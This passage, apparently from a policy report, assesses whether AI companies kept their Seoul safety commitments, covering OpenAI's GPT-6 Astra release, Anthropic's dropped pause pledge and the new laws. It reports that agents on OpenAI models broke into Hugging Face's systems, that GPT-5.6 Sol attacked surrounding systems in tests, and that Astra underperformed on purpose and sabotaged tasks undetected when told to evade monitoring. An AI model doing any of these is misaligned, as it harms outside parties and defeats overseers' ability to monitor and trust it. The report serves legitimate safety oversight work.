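Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. But AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that scores AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind 21% and Meta 5%, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher than Meta.

The two assessments differ mainly because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and found that Meta explained in more detail how a model might lead to a catastrophe and how it would monitor released models, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also scores what companies do. Its heaviest category is risk assessment, which makes up 27% of the total and includes whether companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind scored 29% in this category and Meta 1%, which accounts for about 7.6 of the 16 points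 between them. Google DeepMind also scored 56% for boosting safety research, compared with Meta's 28%, which accounts for another four points.

Meta's lead in the SaferAI study is also too small to mean much. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable evaluators might disagree about some scores. Raising a company's score from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight raises its overall score by about 0.4 points, so three such changes in Google DeepMind's favour would put it ahead.

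The scores in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) are based on what companies publish. A company might do more or less than that, so even a score of 100% doesn't show that it implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way. Nor do the scores show whether a promised process is any good. Meta scored 75% for specifying what security its models need at each level of capability, partly for limiting access to "a small number of experts", in a sentence that also includes the words "commercially practicable". The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which had reached version 3.3 by May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

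The criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. SaferAI adapted them from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it, and Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark aspirational. For example, a company loses marks for having no executive in charge of risk, though the Seoul text requires only that it assign responsibilities. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore does not mean that it kept a third of its promises. The low scores on thresholds and halting are better evidence about compliance, because the Seoul commitments cover both.

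SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a good reason to be cautious about G42's third place. The criteria build on SaferAI's earlier work, so the framework was likely to contain much of what the scorers were looking for. This matters less for the overall finding, since the median is still 18% without G42.

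## Whether companies have kept to their frameworks

A company can break its framework, or it can weaken the framework first and then keep to the weaker version. Paragraph VI of the Seoul text commits companies to follow their frameworks, so a plain violation is a breach, but the clause on evolving approaches gives them some room to rewrite. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is the best-documented test of whether a company followed its own rules, and Anthropic's new policy of the same year is the clearest case of a company changing them. xAI may have both broken its framework and weakened it.

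### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card and published one only in August, the month in which it also replaced its draft framework with a final one. The final framework reportedly left out thresholds from the draft that Grok 4 had exceeded. If so, xAI removed a limit after its model had passed it, which is exactly what setting thresholds in advance should prevent.

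xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody, so it had no framework to break when it released Grok 4. But that defence concedes that xAI had already missed the Seoul deadline by five months. It also doesn't cover the separate promise to assess models before deployment. xAI may have done so, but without a model card outsiders couldn't tell.

It would also be hard to tell if xAI broke the final framework. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that no procedure linked crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

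### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to "halt further development" of any model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it had specified the safeguards and security standards that such a model needs. Models at this level can, roughly, attack many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable.

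On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It was already dealing with a serious incident in which agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

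After the incident, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and testing already met its new security requirements, while many other Astra workloads remained paused. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

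OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the safeguards OpenAI used inside the company. It encrypted saved copies of the model, restricted access to them, and required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Monitors checked all of Astra's tool use and alerted people who could stop it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

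Whether this amounts to the promised halt depends on how one reads the rule. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified suitable standards, so OpenAI can argue that work meeting its new standards could continue. It can also point out that it did not confirm the Critical rating until September. A stricter reader would answer that OpenAI knew on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and never stopped all work on it. The two-week pause doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its promise, because OpenAI attributed the pause to the Hugging Face incident, not the threshold.

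The stricter reader has a better argument about the standard itself. The 2025 framework contained no Critical standard with which outsiders could compare OpenAI's safeguards, and the September system card still applied that framework's definitions. OpenAI was only then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had expected, though not firmly promised, to update the framework first, and it did not. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It is unclear whether the rewritten Preparedness Framework was out by December.

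OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold itself in good faith. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra succeed against real software but not against any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for a lower rating, but it chose the higher one based on its own experts' tests. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

The evidence on the safeguards is more mixed. OpenAI built a test from the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the incident, tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI cautioned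 that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

OpenAI delayed valuable work, and on balance it seems to have followed the purpose of its framework while interpreting "halt" loosely. But almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which also decided when the safeguards were good enough.

### Anthropic's new policy

According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, withdrew that unilateral promise. At each capability threshold, it now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following"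 the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The difference matters most for the more dangerous models. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. If a model could help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. In that case, Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model.

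Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve what it calls highly capable models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise would apply in a close race with a competitor that could not make that case.

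Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it had made the company fall behind.

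The new policy is stronger on accountability. Anthropic promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have an outside party review the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. About once a year, an outside party will also check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. Few signatories promise anything comparable. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps the industry recommendations and the section on competitors.

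Anthropic's earlier promise seems to have been unilateral, although some people doubted this. The company writes that under its previous policy it had promised to bring its models' risks down to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. In a LessWrong discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter granted that an earlier essay on such commitments had discussed "escape clauses" and presented them mainly as a route to regulation. But the essay also stated that developers would delay "if needed", and the commenter thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

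### Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI loosened its rules in 2025. Its first Preparedness Framework let it deploy a model only if the risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version dropped this scale. OpenAI now asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which gives it more room for judgement.

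The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not rely on this exception in *Path to Astra*.

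There is less detail on Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute lists them with Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It asks Google DeepMind and Anthropic to reverse the change, but its main recommendations to Meta don't mention pausing. Google DeepMind and Meta had attached conditions to their frameworks from early 2025, so their pledges were less firm to begin with.

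The newer frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta also cover more topics. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta described risks in more detail and promised to publish a specification of how each frontier model should behave. Counting topics would show progress at both companies, even though their promises to stop had become weaker.

### Whether the changes break the Seoul commitments

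Anthropic can make a reasonable case that its new policy is consistent with the Seoul commitments. Signatories expected their approaches to evolve and agreed to explain the changes publicly, which Anthropic did at length. They may also define their thresholds by estimated risk, and Anthropic could argue that the relevant risk is how much its model adds when other dangerous models already exist. No outsider has shown that Anthropic has released a model under the new policy that the old one would have stopped.

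The case against Anthropic rests on the halt commitment in paragraph IV, which makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic's policy now includes a procedure for going ahead when the industry's systems pose a high absolute risk, if Anthropic can justify the decision partly by the smaller risk its own models add. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that depends heavily on this argument. The approval requirement makes such a decision harder, but paragraph IV still rules it out.

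The case against Anthropic is stronger. Its framework makes its commitment to halt depend on competitors, so it no longer contains what paragraph IV requires. The clause on evolving approaches does not permit this, because any signatory could then drop the central promise by publishing an argument about competition. Anthropic has not, however, been shown to have developed or released a model in breach of paragraph IV. OpenAI's exception raises a milder form of the same problem, since a company that lowers its safeguards because of a rival may still leave a risk above its original threshold.

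The argument about competitors at least explains why a company might want a joint promise. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that all of these statements depended on several companies, including Chinese ones, stopping together under verifiable terms. None of the three companies offered to stop first, although under the Seoul halt commitment each signatory had agreed to stop if its own model became too dangerous, whether or not others did.

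### The Future of Life Institute's index

For its July 2026 index, the institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Seven of the nine are Seoul signatories, and the index has a separate entry on whether each had published and implemented its framework.

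| Signatory | Entry on the Seoul commitments | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published, implementation in progress | C | C |
| Meta | Published and substantially implemented | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Published, implementation in progress | D | F |
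| Z.ai | Not published | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not published | F | F |

The entries on implementation are weak evidence of compliance. Anthropic's entry comes from its own answer to the institute's survey, and xAI did not answer the survey. The entries also measure a company against its current framework, so a company can improve its entry by promising less. Anthropic and Meta have the best entries, and the institute counts both among the companies that weakened their pledges to pause.

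The reviewers noticed the weakening and called it a "moving goalpost". One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is harsher than Anthropic's text supports, because the policy still requires the company to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. But Russell had identified a real change, since the policy allows Anthropic to proceed with a model whose absolute risk it considers significant.

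Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Russell and David Krueger, another reviewer, are prominent critics of the industry. A different panel might have given higher grades, especially for existential safety, in which no company did better than a D+. The reviewers' views have less effect on the assessment of whether Mistral and Z.ai published a framework.

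Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It argues that its business customers can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe. This is a fair argument about who should control AI, but it does not explain why Mistral published no framework, since a company that releases its models' weights can still name the risks that would stop it from releasing them.

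### How little outsiders can verify

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies' public conduct against the promises they had made to the White House from 2023 onwards, a method that depends heavily on what companies disclose. The average company earned only a little over half of the possible score, and the average for securing model weights was 17%.

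That figure could mean that companies protect their weights badly, or that they protect them well but disclose little because details might help a thief. Compliance with the halt commitment is also hard to judge, because outsiders usually do not hear about a model that a company decided not to train, or one that it trained and used internally despite a warning from its staff.

### What the law now enforces

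California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, which includes the largest American developers but probably not Magic or Cohere.

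SB 53 doesn't specify where companies must set their thresholds or require them to commit to halting. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic's change in February.

Companies can also separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets SB 53 and the European rules. Its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic likewise covers SB 53's requirements in separate documents. Regulators may find it harder to enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary documents.

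The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give a safety framework to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, whose duties for these models have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine companies was due to begin in August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission or California has yet penalised a signatory.

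Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the code, according to the Future of Life Institute, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, though the AI Act still applies to it. The institute found no public position on the code from Z.ai. Companies don't have to publish the full framework they give to the AI Office. Mistral may therefore have given regulators a framework that the public hasn't seen. That would be useful for safety but would not fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul.

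As Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, six companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The agreement is voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.
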